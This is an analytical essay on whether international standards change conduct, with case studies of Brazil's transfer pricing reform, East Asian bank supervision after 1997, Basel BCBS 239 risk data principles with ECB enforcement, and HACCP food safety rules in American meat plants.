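The United States did more than any other country to promote the arm's length principle. According to the OECD's *United States Transfer Pricing Country Profile* (2025), the country follows the principle but gives the OECD's Guidelines no formal status at home because it has detailed regulations of its own.

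China and India also apply the principle, but their tax authorities interpret it in ways that leave more profit at home. In the United Nations' manual on transfer pricing for developing countries, both argued that a multinational's local company should earn extra profit when the group benefits from low local costs or a large local market. In 2015, India also introduced a narrow range of acceptable prices, from the 35th to the 65th percentile of comparable results. Brazil's new rules use the 25th to the 75th percentile when comparisons are uncertain, according to the OECD's *Brazil Transfer Pricing Country Profile* (2026). A company at the 30th percentile could therefore satisfy auditors in Brazil but not in India, even though both countries apply the arm's length principle.

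In 2024 the OECD tried to make the method easier by adding an optional simplified approach for routine marketing and distribution, designed with poorly resourced tax authorities in mind. Adoption has started slowly. *OECD Updates Transfer Pricing Profiles For 12 Countries* (McLoone, 2025) reports that none of the 12 countries whose profiles the OECD updated in July 2025 had adopted the approach.

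Critics such as the political scientist Martin Hearson argue that the rules favour richer states. Searching for comparable sales takes trained staff and good data, and multinationals can often afford more of both than a developing country's tax office. Developing countries now help draft revisions through the Inclusive Framework, but the OECD's members still have the final say over the text. At a 2017 tax congress in Rio de Janeiro, the general reporter on transfer pricing urged developing countries to "stop importing solutions for tax problems that they do not have" (Kluwer International Tax Blog, 2018).

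In the example above, country B would lose half its taxable profit by adopting A's method. A worldwide formula might not treat poorer countries better, since one that weighted expensive equipment would also assign most of the profit to industrialised countries. But the criticism limits what adoption figures can show, because a government may adopt the common standard because investors and treaty partners already use it, while believing that a different standard would have served it better.

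### Brazil's change of system

Brazil's 1996 law drew on the OECD's 1979 report but, like country B, relied on fixed margins. The OECD (2022) profile of Brazil shows that the law had no methods based on comparing or splitting profits. Companies could generally choose whichever permitted method produced the smallest adjustment. Chambers and Partners' *Transfer Pricing 2025* (2025) describes the system as simple and not very controversial during its 27 years.

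In 2018 the OECD and Brazil's tax authority began a joint review of the system, and they published the results the next year. The OECD's *Transfer Pricing in Brazil* found that the old rules were easy to administer, but that they taxed some companies twice and let others move profit abroad. The tax authority wanted any reform to keep the rules simple.

Four explanations for the reform have some support. The government gave three of them in the Ministério da Economia's *EM nº 00448/2022 ME* (2022), the memorandum it sent to the president with the new rules.

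Brazil had sought OECD membership since 2017. The OECD requires candidates to accept the arm's length principle as set out in its Guidelines, and the ministry warned that the differences in Brazil's rules could block its entry.

The United States normally lets its companies subtract income tax paid abroad from their American tax bill. In January 2022, the US Treasury restricted this credit to taxes from countries whose rules followed the arm's length principle. The ministry concluded that Brazilian income tax no longer qualified, which made investment in Brazil more expensive for American companies, and called for immediate reform.

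**Business demand.** Fifty-one multinationals based in 11 jurisdictions answered a questionnaire for the joint review. Some described double taxation as an unrecoverable cost of operating in Brazil, and others said they avoided investing there.

*The Future of Transfer Pricing in Brazil* (Kluwer International Tax Blog, 2019) says that Brazilian tax officials had come to understand international tax much better, partly by attending OECD working parties.

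The American rule cannot have started the reform, because Brazil's joint review with the OECD began four years earlier, but it may have sped the reform up. International Tax Review's *Brazil's efforts to adhere to international TP standards* argues that the bid for OECD membership set the agenda and the American rule gave it momentum. However, the OECD opened accession talks with Brazil in the same month that the US Treasury issued its rule, and the Brazilian government acted at the end of that year. We therefore cannot tell from the timing which of the two led the government to turn its plan into legislation.

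Business demand is a weaker explanation. Foreign companies had complained of double taxation under the old system, which lasted 27 years, and not all Brazilian companies wanted the change. Meira (2023) reported in *Medida Provisória 1.152/22 aumentará tributação de multinacionais brasileiras que vendem commodities* that Brazilian multinationals expected to pay more tax under the new rules. Learning probably helped, since the officials' views were changing before the American rule existed. But the evidence for this is one practitioner's judgement, and the same officials were by then working towards membership.

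The new law reached the second of the five steps of adoption, a national rule, in June 2023. Enforcement has barely begun. Auditors can reopen the first mandatory year until the end of 2029, and in January 2026 Brazil had still not issued the regulations that would let companies agree their prices with the tax authority in advance. OECD texts remain subordinate to national law. *Major changes to Brazil's transfer pricing rules* (Laws of Brazil, 2022, updated November 2026) advises companies to start from the Brazilian statute and regulations. The Guidelines help to interpret those rules only in versions that the tax authority has approved, and only where they do not conflict with Brazilian law.

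### How far Brazil answers the selection problem

Before endorsing the arm's length principle, Brazil used a different rule for 27 years while most of its trading partners converged on the principle, so its earlier conduct gives a reasonable idea of what it would have kept doing. The long refusal also counts against a simple coordination explanation, because a widely used standard was available throughout and the benefit of sharing it was not enough to make Brazil switch. The Guidelines were no more binding in 2022 than in 1996, but the consequences of ignoring them now included a possible bar to OECD membership and the loss of American tax credits. That fits the view that guidance spreads through pressure from powerful states and markets.

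The Guidelines still affected what Brazil did. Without outside pressure, the government might have repaired its fixed-margin rules, for example by ending companies' free choice of method. Instead, the general part of the new law incorporates the first three chapters of the Guidelines, and its special part reflects the main ideas of five more. Coordination helps explain why the OECD and the US Treasury pressed for this text in particular, since a common standard gave them both something specific to require.

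But Brazil chose to apply for OECD membership, and its government may have been ready to change its tax rules for the same reasons it wanted to join. This selection problem is harder to rule out in many other countries. By the end of 2024, the OECD had given more than 50 countries in-depth help with transfer pricing and countering related tax avoidance, and 42 of them had passed or were drafting laws in line with international standards. Governments that accept such help have probably already decided to legislate, and many had no earlier system to compare with the new one.

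## Can governments hide that they are not complying? Bank supervision in East Asia

Anyone could see that Brazil rejected the OECD's tax guidelines, because the fixed margins were in its statute. Bank supervision is harder to check, because a government can write an international capital standard into law while its supervisors let banks treat bad loans as good ones. Outsiders can't see this by reading the law. Several East Asian governments had reason to do this after 1997, when a financial crisis spread from Thailand across the region and most of them pledged to adopt international standards.

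### The campaign after the crisis

Officials in rich countries mostly blamed the crisis on weak supervision and on close ties between banks, companies and politicians. Others blamed volatile international capital flows, though *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) notes that they also came to accept that domestic regulation had failed. Better statistics had not prevented the crisis. After Mexico's 1994 crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, had introduced a standard for publishing economic data. Thailand began posting data under it in September 1996, ten months before its own crisis broke.

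The G7 then asked specialised bodies to write standards of good financial governance and gave the IMF and the World Bank the job of spreading them, as Walter (2008) recounts in *Governing finance*. These bodies produced twelve sets of key standards, on subjects from accounting to insolvency. For banks, the main text was the Basel Committee's Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, published in September 1997. Its 25 principles include rules on minimum capital, the valuation of loans and lending to a bank's own associates. The first calls for supervisors who are independent of politicians and have enough money, legal protection and power to enforce the rules.

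Since the standards were voluntary, their sponsors relied on investors to see which countries met them and charge the others more to borrow. The IMF made regulatory reforms a prominent condition of its rescue loans in Asia, and in 1999 it began to consider compliance in its regular reviews of member countries. The IMF and the World Bank also offered detailed assessments, but a government could decline to take part or to publish the result. By February 2004, Hong Kong had published ten reports and South Korea nine, while China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published none.

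Walter doubted that the two lenders wanted to expose failures. Announcing that a country's banks were short of capital could start a run on them and force the government to spend money it did not have. The lenders could leave market-sensitive information out of published reports, which private analysts complained were out of date and too dense to use.

### Four places where compliance fails

Walter identifies four points between the legislature and the private firm where a standard can fail. The legislature may refuse to pass the necessary law (ratification failure). If the law passes, the government may decide not to enforce it strictly (regulatory forbearance), for example by letting insolvent banks stay open. The government may also want enforcement but have officials who lack the skills, take bribes or obstruct the policy (administrative failure). Finally, private firms may ignore the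 standard, particularly where courts are weak.

Four kinds of failure can block three of the five steps of adoption. Ratification failure blocks the national rule, forbearance and administrative failure block enforcement, and private defection blocks company conduct. Outsiders can easily see that a parliament has rejected a bill, but they struggle to tell the other failures apart. A government that has promised reforms to a lender would rather blame its bureaucracy than admit it chose to be lenient. It can also create the weakness it blames by underfunding the supervisor. An understaffed supervisor is therefore weak evidence that a government was willing to comply.

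### The cost of complying and the cost of checking

Stricter bank supervision has immediate costs for a small number of banks and borrowers, while its benefits are uncertain, delayed and spread across the whole economy. The costs were especially high in East Asia. Families controlled many companies through opaque chains of ownership, and these companies borrowed from banks with which they had long relationships. After the crisis, many of the companies could not repay their loans, so accurate accounts would have shown that some banks were insolvent.

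Walter predicts that when compliance is expensive and hard for outsiders to check, governments will comply only on paper.

| | Complying costs little | Complying costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can check cheaply** | Standards for publishing economic data | No example |
| **Outsiders can check only at high cost** | Other standards on openness in economic policy | Bank supervision, accounting, corporate governance, money laundering |

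The reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let c be the cost of real compliance, p the chance that outsiders detect non-compliance and F the penalty if they do, such as dearer loans. A government that adopts a standard only on paper expects to lose p × F, so hiding non-compliance pays when

c > p × F.

If a government loses 10 by complying and 40 by being caught not complying, real compliance is the better choice only if the probability of detection, p, is above 0.25. If p is 0.1, a government that adopts the standard only on paper loses 4 on average, while one that really complies loses 10. Everyone notices an open refusal, so a government that refuses openly loses the full 40. Governments will therefore adopt the standard whether or not they intend to comply.

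A financial crisis raises both the penalty for being caught faking compliance and the cost of real compliance. Lenders and investors press harder for reform, but honest accounting also forces more banks to close. If the penalty rose from 40 to 60 and the cost from 10 to 30, the chance of detection needed to make a government comply would double from one in four to one in two. For this reason, Walter expects the gap between formal and real compliance to widen in a severe crisis.

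### Published statistics and company accounts

To test the prediction, Walter compared the IMF's data publication standard with international accounting standards. Anyone can look up on an IMF website whether a country meets the data standard, and private firms bear little of the cost. Accounting standards are expensive for companies, and even experts find it hard to judge how closely national rules match them. At the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met the data standard, and none had fully adopted international accounting standards or their American equivalent. Of 18 countries that had suffered major banking crises, 14 met the data standard and one had fully adopted either set of accounting standards.

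The contrast did not hold worldwide. About 29 per cent of all IMF members met the data standard, and 30 per cent of the countries with known accounting rules had adopted one of the two sets of accounting standards. In East Asia, the figure of zero for accounting standards overstates the difference because it counts only full adoption. China and Hong Kong had adopted the international standards in part, and most countries in the region had recently revised their national rules.

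Because one cell of Walter's table is empty, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of compliance costs from the effect of how hard compliance is to check. Accounting standards cost more to follow and are harder to check, so either could explain why governments avoided them. A rule that was expensive to follow but easy to check would be much more informative.

The accounting figures are also poor evidence of hiding, since they show that governments openly declined to adopt the standards. Under the inequality, a government that can easily conceal its conduct should adopt the text and ignore it. Walter argues that outsiders put little pressure on Asian governments to adopt the accounting standards, so refusing did them little harm. The data standard has the opposite weakness, because countries can pass by publishing the required figures and the IMF has little ability to check their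 accuracy.

World Bank staff found more direct evidence of concealment in 38 assessments of accounting and auditing in the Bank's client countries. In *Implementation of International Accounting and Auditing Standards*, Hegarty, Gielen and Hirata Barros (2004) concluded that governments had concentrated on passing laws and had mostly neglected the incentives to obey them. In one country, banks' published accounts described their method for estimating loan losses in wording that exactly matched the international standard, which required them to estimate the future payments they expected from each loan. Several banks told the assessors that they actually applied fixed percentages based on how many days late a payment was, which a reader of the accounts could not have discovered.

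Such banks may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Hegarty and colleagues also describe a central bank whose regulations required fixed percentages, so a bank could face two incompatible rules. They caution that their sample of accounts does not represent all companies.

### Capital ratios in East Asia

The Basel Committee's 1988 accord required banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. About 90 per cent of the countries in a World Bank survey reported adopting this minimum. Walter compared the average capital ratios that banks reported in early 2002 with grades from Moody's, a credit rating company. The grades run from A to E and disregard the chance that a government would rescue a failing bank.

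| | Average reported capital ratio, early 2002 (%) | Moody's financial strength grade, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4 | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3 | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0 | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1 | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6 | D+ |
| United States | 12.4 | B |
| South Korea | 10.8 | D- |
| Japan | 10.5 | D- |

Indonesia's banks reported far higher capital ratios than American banks, yet Moody's gave them its lowest grade. A bank's reported ratio depends on how honestly it values its loans. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and loans of 100, and the loans count at full value after adjusting for risk. It reports a ratio of 10 per cent. If borrowers have stopped repaying loans worth 20 and the bank will recover only half of that, it has lost 10 and has no capital left. But it can keep reporting 10 per cent as long as its supervisor lets it classify those loans as sound.

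From April 2000, Thailand's rules let banks treat some renegotiated loans as sound immediately, whereas American rules required six months of repayments first. Singapore's regulator made DBS, the Singaporean bank that owned Thai Danu Bank, disclose the Thai bank's position under both countries' rules. At the end of 2001, bad loans made up 5.8 per cent of Thai Danu's total under Thai rules and 27.7 per cent under Singapore's. By Singapore's standards, Thai Danu was technically insolvent. A year later the figures were 5.1 and 25.4 per cent, so disclosure had not closed the gap.

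This comparison is better evidence than the Moody's grades because it applies two sets of rules to the same loans on the same date. Walter reports a similar pattern at a second Thai bank with a Singaporean owner, but two banks are too few to show how large the problem was nationally. The grades cover many more banks, but they measure overall financial strength, so a bank could have an accurate capital ratio and still get a low grade because it was losing money. The ratios and grades are also a year apart.

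Thailand did not break an explicit international rule either. The 1988 accord had weak rules on provisions for bad loans and on what counted as capital, so a supervisor could respect the 8 per cent minimum and still defeat its purpose. Japan did so by letting banks count tax credits as capital, though the banks could use them only against future profits. These credits made up more than half of the core capital of its major banks, many of which were earning too little to use them.

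The low grades suggest that investors were not fooled. If so, governments could keep tolerating weak banks because the penalty was too small, even though detection was likely. Honest accounting would have been very expensive. The rating company Fitch thought that if Japan had adopted just the American limit on tax credits, most of its important banks would probably have needed new capital, nationalisation or closure. Walter considers much of the forbearance justifiable, though it could cause problems later. South Korea, for example, let its banks expand rapidly into credit cards to rebuild their profits, and the lending boom ended in a new wave of bad loans.

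Singapore and Hong Kong set their minimum ratios at 12 per cent, above the accord's requirement. The crisis had done less damage to their banks and companies, so strict rules were less of a burden. Wealth alone does not explain the difference, because Japan was rich too. An independent regulator does not explain it either, since Singapore's deputy prime minister headed its supervisory authority. All these places applied the same international rule, and outsiders found it about equally hard to check. Their different conduct is therefore good evidence that the burden of compliance matters, but weaker evidence on whether easier checking would have changed anything.

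### Why some supervisors enforced the rules

Walter's 2008 book followed Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand and found "mock" compliance in all four, to varying degrees. He concluded that outside pressure brings little lasting change unless domestic politicians, institutions and firms support it.

*Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey, 2006) reached a similar conclusion from a study of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan between 1988 and 2003. All three formally complied with the capital accord for most of that time, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Compliance was real to a high degree only in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in South Korea in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Pressure from markets and foreign governments helped to produce formal compliance, but real compliance also needed enforcement by a capable domestic authority. *Do markets enhance convergence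 on international standards?* (Chey, 2007) used South Korea and Taiwan to challenge the idea that markets bring about convergence.

South Korea does not fit the cost argument well. Chey dates its real compliance to the years around the crisis, when strict rules were most expensive and Walter's theory predicts a wider gap. Walter judged the gap in Korea to be smaller than in Thailand or Indonesia, but the credit card boom shows that its authorities were still lenient in places. The inequality treats a government as a single actor that hides from foreigners, but a supervisor who wants sound banks can inspect their loan books and close the worst banks, whatever foreign investors can see. Such supervision fits the learning view better than the pressure view, provided that officials have come to value the standard for themselves.

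Later figures show that a country's formal minimum reveals little about its compliance. In *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, Walter (2014) found that almost no country reported capital below the Basel minimum. By 2010, 53 of 132 countries had set a higher minimum, and the strictest formal rules were concentrated in poorer countries. Some of these governments may have been trying to make weak banks look safe, as Walter thinks happened in Indonesia, where unreported bad loans more than offset capital ratios of around 20 per cent. Others may have wanted larger reserves because they could not afford to rescue their banks. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has compared its members' rules with its latest standards, Basel III. This makes lenient rules easier to detect, but supervisors can still be lenient in applying strict ones.

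Indonesia has since allowed outsiders to assess its bank supervision. The IMF and World Bank's *Indonesia Basel Core Principles Assessment* (2010) examined its compliance with the Core Principles, and the IMF's *Indonesia* (2024) found good baseline supervision but recommended building more capacity. The IMF also reported substantial progress since 2017, though it still wanted the law to make bank safety the supervisor's primary responsibility. The improvement suggests that Indonesia's earlier failures were partly due to the cost of the crisis and a lack of capacity, both of which can ease with time. However, this evidence comes from the IMF, which Walter suspected of being tactful in its assessments.

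### Whether compliance goes with sounder banks

Even real compliance is only worth its cost if the standard works. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2010), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk*, examined whether banks were safer in countries that complied more fully with the Core Principles. They used data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and measured each bank's safety with a Z-score:

Z = (capital as a share of assets + average return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of that return.

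A bank with capital of 8 per cent, an average return of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent has a Z-score of 6. Its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank. The study found no robust association between Z-scores and compliance, whether with the principles overall or with individual groups of them. The result was the same when the Z-score was calculated for each country's whole banking system. Compliance was not associated with greater bank efficiency either, according to Central Banking's *IMF paper finds no link between efficiency and Basel compliance*, a report on a 2015 study.

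The principles may do little for bank safety, but inaccurate compliance scores could also produce this result. The scores come from IMF and World Bank assessments. If assessors make random mistakes, a real association between compliance and bank safety will look weaker than it is. If they are also generous to weak supervisors, the scores will hide some of the important differences between supervisors.

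The Z-scores have a related problem because they rely on banks' reported capital and profits. Thai Danu Bank looked solvent under Thai rules and insolvent under Singapore's. Lax supervision can therefore raise a bank's Z-score while making it riskier, which would conceal any benefit of strict supervision.

*Banking on the Principles*, an earlier study by Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel (2008), partly avoided this problem by using Moody's grades. It found that banks had better grades in countries that complied more fully with the principles on providing information. The result held after accounting for the quality of national institutions, economic conditions and the possibility that sound banks make compliance easier. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect. Moody's may have rewarded disclosure because it reduced uncertainty, even where the banks were no safer. But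 the earlier study got broadly similar results with Z-scores, so the choice of measure does not fully explain why the two studies differ. The earlier study advised countries to consider putting information ahead of the other principles, and the later null result weakens the case for that advice.

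## Do broad principles change how companies manage risk? Bank risk data and food hazard plans

The Core Principles describe how supervisors should oversee banks. The Basel Committee has also issued guidance on how banks should manage their own risks, and supervisors have repeatedly graded the world's largest banks against one such text. It is a process standard, which covers how an organisation manages risk rather than limiting the result. AI developers' safety frameworks are similar, as is an older food industry method in which each factory works out where contamination could occur and how to prevent it. The banking and food standards both leave much of the method to the company, but most large banks missed their deadline by years, while American meat plants invested heavily within a few years of their rule.

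### What the Basel Committee asked of banks

When the financial crisis began in 2007, many large banks could not quickly work out how much they could lose if a particular borrower failed. A bank might have lent to a company in Paris, traded derivatives with it in London and bought its bonds in New York, with each office keeping its records in a separate computer system. Staff had to assemble the total for the directors by hand.

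The Basel Committee responded to this weakness with its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239. Eleven of the 14 principles apply to banks. Two cover governance and computer systems, four cover how a bank gathers data on its risks, and five cover the reports that reach its directors. The other three are for supervisors, who should review compliance, act on failures and cooperate across borders. Banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system had until January 2016 to comply, and banks that joined this group later had three years.

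Some of the requirements are concrete. A bank should keep a dictionary of its data terms so that every office uses them the same way, and independent staff should check that its systems work. But the principles don't set a maximum number of days for producing a report. A bank should produce risk data "in a timely manner", and the exact timing depends on the type of risk and the bank's profile. Senior managers set the requirements for accuracy.

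The Committee expected the benefits to outweigh the costs for banks in the long run. It also foresaw that banks might delay because new systems are expensive, the benefits come later and memories of the crisis would fade. Supervisors could respond by testing a bank with a sudden request for data, making it hold extra capital or limiting its growth.

### Ratings ten years later

Supervisors rate their banks on each principle from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (full compliance). A 3 means only minor work remains, and a 2 means the bank needs significant work. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), which used data from June 2022, two of 31 banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. In the previous review, published in 2020, no bank was fully compliant.

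The count of two makes the banks look worse than they were, because most had reached a 3 or a 4 across the principles. Suppose each bank independently had an 80 per cent chance of scoring 4 on each of the eleven principles. Its chance of scoring 4 on all of them would be 0.8¹¹, or about 9 per cent, so on average fewer than three banks in 31 would do so. Real scores are not independent, since a bank with poor computer systems will struggle with several principles at once, but counting only the banks with top marks on everything is still a poor guide to how the typical bank performed.

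Banks' ratings improved overall between 2017 and 2022, but little of that improvement is visible after 2019. Average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022, and one bank dropped to the lowest rating for governance.

The Basel Committee cautioned that tougher inspection in some jurisdictions might explain part of the variation. Suppose a bank has ten serious defects and a desk review finds three. The bank then repairs four, and on-site inspectors find five of the remaining six. Its recorded defects rise from three to five, although its actual defects fall from ten to six. The pandemic and other shocks had a similar effect by exposing weaknesses that supervisors had not known about. Lower ratings are therefore weak evidence that banks got worse, but even by the higher ratings, banks still had a great deal of work to do long after the deadline.

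Many banks had set up programmes to comply but had underfunded them, limited their scope or given them too little attention from the board. Several had underestimated how much their computer projects depended on one another. Some banks had a better reason for delay, having extended their programmes to more subsidiaries and newer risks.

Enforcement was also weak. Supervisors mostly sent letters or required independent reviews, and very rarely demanded extra capital or restricted payouts to shareholders. Some jurisdictions never wrote the principles into their national rules, though all of them supported adoption. For banks in those places, the second step of adoption never happened and the third barely did.

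The review describes real organisational change at some banks. One bank created a central data office that answers to a board member. Another made named staff responsible for the quality of each piece of data from entry to final report, and its chief executive chaired a monthly committee to track progress. Supervisors selected these cases to illustrate good practice, so we cannot tell how common such changes are. The review also had no comparable group of banks outside the principles, so we cannot tell how many banks would have modernised their systems anyway. The Committee still lists this review as current.

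### The European Central Bank's attempts to enforce the principles

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2016 it began a review of 25 of them and found that none fully followed the principles. Many monthly risk reports took 40 or more working days to produce, according to the ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024). At that speed, directors would receive January's figures in late March.

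The ECB wrote to all the banks in 2019 to demand faster improvement, but concluded in the 2024 guide that progress was still "generally insufficient". The guide explained how the ECB applied existing European law on bank governance, and created no new legal requirements. It used the Basel principles as a benchmark of good practice but made their broad language more specific. Under those principles, a bank should have "strong governance arrangements", while the ECB expects it to put one or two members of its top management in charge of data governance and to set detailed indicators of data quality.

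Between 2022 and 2024 the ECB also sent inspectors to about a third of the banks it directly supervises. The ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) lists what the first inspections found, including inattentive boards, inflexible old systems and staff who repeatedly corrected the same errors by hand because nobody had fixed them at the source. In a separate set of reviews in 2024, every bank sampled had a data governance framework, but many frameworks left out subsidiaries or important reports, and banks repeatedly failed to give a credible date for finishing the work.

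These findings resemble nominal adoption, but a willing bank could also have a complete framework and unfinished systems, because replacing systems it uses every day is slow, costly and risky. The ECB's finding that boards had often failed to give the work enough attention weakens that explanation, since board attention is largely within a bank's control.

In December 2024 the ECB approved a strategy covering all the banks it supervises directly, with deadlines for fixing problems and, as a last resort, repeated financial penalties. In its priorities for 2026 to 2028, the ECB (2025) reported that the average score for risk data had not improved in the 2025 assessments, and it planned more inspections. The ECB's annual report on 2025 again found insufficient progress that year, but gradual progress over three years, including greater involvement by senior managers.

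The ECB got faster results on climate risk. In 2022 almost 80 per cent of banks had only basic practices for managing it, or none. The ECB gave banks a final deadline of the end of 2024. Over 2023 and 2024 it issued 37 binding decisions, 31 of which provided for daily penalties if the bank missed the deadline. The ECB reports that the vast majority of banks complied early and that all banks now have frameworks for climate stress tests.

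Binding decisions backed by penalties probably helped. But the climate work may have been easier, because a bank can design a climate stress test without replacing the computer systems in all its branches. Having a stress-testing framework is also an easy standard to meet, as the risk data reviews showed.

### Hazard plans in food factories

Food makers use a process standard called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and a US Army laboratory to make safe food for astronauts. Testing the finished food destroyed it, and proving a batch safe would have used up much of the batch, so Pillsbury decided to control each stage of production instead. It presented the method publicly in 1971.

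HACCP has seven principles. A dairy that pasteurises milk could apply them like this:

1. Analyse the hazards. Raw milk can contain harmful bacteria.
2. Identify the critical control points, the stages at which control is essential. Here it is the pasteuriser.
3. Set a critical limit for each. The milk must stay at 72°C or above for at least 15 seconds.
4. Monitor the limit. A recording thermometer tracks the temperature.
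5. Decide what to do if the process misses the limit. A valve sends underheated milk back to be heated again.
6. Verify that the system works. Staff check the thermometer against a more accurate one.
7. Keep records, which inspectors can read later.

A cannery or a slaughterhouse would identify different hazards and set different limits. The standard is therefore broad about what a company must control, but once the company has chosen a limit, staff and inspectors can use a thermometer to check whether it is met.

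### Why HACCP spread

The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted guidelines for applying HACCP in 1993. That year, the European Community passed a directive requiring food businesses to use several HACCP principles, and from 2006 a later regulation required nearly all food businesses other than farms to apply all of them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued a HACCP rule for seafood in 1995, and the Department of Agriculture issued one for meat and poultry in 1996.

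Codex did not start this process. An advisory committee to the US government had set out the seven principles in 1989, and the European directive came a few weeks before the Codex guidelines. National and international committees were considering the same ideas at the same time, so we cannot infer from the dates that governments acted because Codex had endorsed the method.

Outbreaks gave them a separate reason to act. In the winter of 1992–93, undercooked hamburgers from the American restaurant chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill, and four children died. The Department of Agriculture proposed its meat rule two years later. Trade mattered too, particularly for poorer countries. Foreign companies that wanted to sell fish to Americans had to meet the American seafood rule, whatever their own governments thought of Codex. From 1995, world trade law also gave Codex standards more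 weight.

Outbreaks can explain why governments tightened their food laws, but not why so many chose the same seven principles. The sociologist David Demortain emphasises the role of scientific experts, who worked with companies, governments and international bodies to turn one manufacturer's procedure into a general concept. This account fits the learning view, because specialists supported the method before most governments required it. It also makes Codex's influence hard to isolate, because some of the same people were advising national authorities. HACCP is therefore better evidence of whether process standards change company practice than of whether international guidance changes government policy.

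### What changed in American meat plants

The 1996 rule combined two kinds of standard. Every plant had to write and follow a HACCP plan, starting with the largest in January 1998 and ending with the smallest in January 2000. The Department of Agriculture also tested raw meat for salmonella and compared the results with a limit for each product. For chickens, the limit was the national average before the rule, 20 per cent of carcasses testing positive. Inspectors sampled 51 carcasses, and a plant failed if more than 12 tested positive.

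If a fraction p of a plant's carcasses carry salmonella, and the samples are independent, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(51, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 12,

where C(51, k) is the number of ways to choose k carcasses from 51. A plant at the 20 per cent limit would pass about four times in five. At 30 per cent it would pass about one time in five, and at 40 per cent about one time in a hundred. The Department could therefore identify a bad plant without having to prove what was wrong with its plan.

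Plants invested in food safety as well as writing documents. Michael Ollinger, Danna Moore and Ram Chandran analysed a national survey of plants for the Department in 2004. They estimated that the industry spent about $380 million a year between 1996 and 2000 to comply with the rule, and made $570 million of long-term investments to do so. Plants invested another $360 million in food safety that the rule did not require, which suggests that customers were also demanding safer meat. The estimates rely on plants' own reports of their spending and their reasons for it.

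In the first years of the rule, chickens tested positive for salmonella at roughly half the earlier rate. In 2001, a federal appeals court agreed with Supreme Beef, a Texas company that had repeatedly failed the tests, that the bacteria could have been in the meat it bought. The Department could then no longer close a plant merely for failing the salmonella tests. The share of positive chicken samples rose from 11.5 per cent in 2002 to 16.3 per cent in 2005. It fell to 7.3 per cent in 2008, after the Department began testing poor performers more often and then publishing their names.

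Plants had HACCP plans throughout these years, so the plans alone cannot explain the rise and fall. The timing suggests that plants responded to the consequences of failing a test. But the Department designed the tests to check individual plants, not to estimate national contamination. The rule also covered every federally inspected plant by 2000, which left no comparison group.

The results for minced beef were similar. Since 1994 the Department had treated raw minced beef containing E. coli O157, the strain in the hamburger outbreak, as illegal to sell. In late 2002 it told beef plants to reassess whether their HACCP plans dealt with this hazard. The share of positive samples fell from 0.78 per cent that year to 0.17 per cent in 2004. But pressure from buyers after a very large beef recall in the summer of 2002 may have caused some of the improvement.

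Evidence on illness is more mixed. In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared infections in 2010 with those in 1996–98 at ten surveillance sites. E. coli O157 infections were 44 per cent lower, while salmonella infections had not fallen significantly. This contrast is consistent with the difference in law, since plants could still sell raw chicken that contained salmonella. But people also catch salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets, so cleaner chicken might have prevented some infections without lowering the total.

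### Freedom of method and proof of failure

Bank supervisors have good reasons to keep their principles broad. The Basel Committee reported that supervisors welcomed the variety of banks' methods and did not want them to converge. A bank that mainly lends to households needs different reports from one that trades derivatives, and a uniform deadline could lead both to produce fast but inaccurate figures. Broad principles can also cover events that nobody planned for. The ECB found that banks with strong data systems adjusted their limits on lending to the sectors worst affected by the pandemic, although the principles did not mention pandemics.

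Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made a more general case in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), using food safety as one example. They argued that requiring companies to plan their own controls makes most sense when companies differ greatly and regulators struggle to measure results. A regulator could instead prescribe the best equipment if every company faced the same hazard, or set a limit and let companies choose how to meet it if results were easy to measure.

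This argument also explains why such standards are hard to enforce. Regulators choose them partly because they cannot easily measure results, so they have to judge the quality of a company's management instead. A company can answer that it has used its discretion differently. Some banks told supervisors, in some cases for several years, that they complied fully with BCBS 239 while they were running long programmes to repair faulty data. Most of these banks read the principles as not covering all the data problems they were having. A supervisor may think that reading is wrong, but this is difficult to prove because the text is so broad.

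HACCP reduces this difficulty by requiring companies to turn a broad duty into limits that others can check. An inspector who finds that milk reached only 68°C can show that the dairy missed its own limit, without debating whether its managers take safety seriously. American law also requires federal inspectors to be present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, so plants cannot prepare for a single visit and then relax.

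A checkable limit does not help if the company has overlooked the hazard. In 2005 an outbreak of E. coli O157 in south Wales infected more than 150 people, many of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy. The public inquiry led by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington traced it to a butcher that supplied cooked meat to schools. The butcher had a HACCP plan but used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat, and inspectors had not acted on serious flaws in the plan. The United States had a partial safeguard against this kind of failure because it tested the meat as well as reading the records.

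BCBS 239 could support a similar combination. Banks already have to decide how quickly they need each report, so a supervisor could hold them to their own deadlines, much as a food inspector checks a factory against its temperature limit. Some supervisors also run fire drills, in which a bank must produce figures for an imagined crisis within a short time. A late or inaccurate answer is direct evidence of failure, and the bank can still choose how to fix the problem. The Basel Committee recommended that supervisors use these drills more often.

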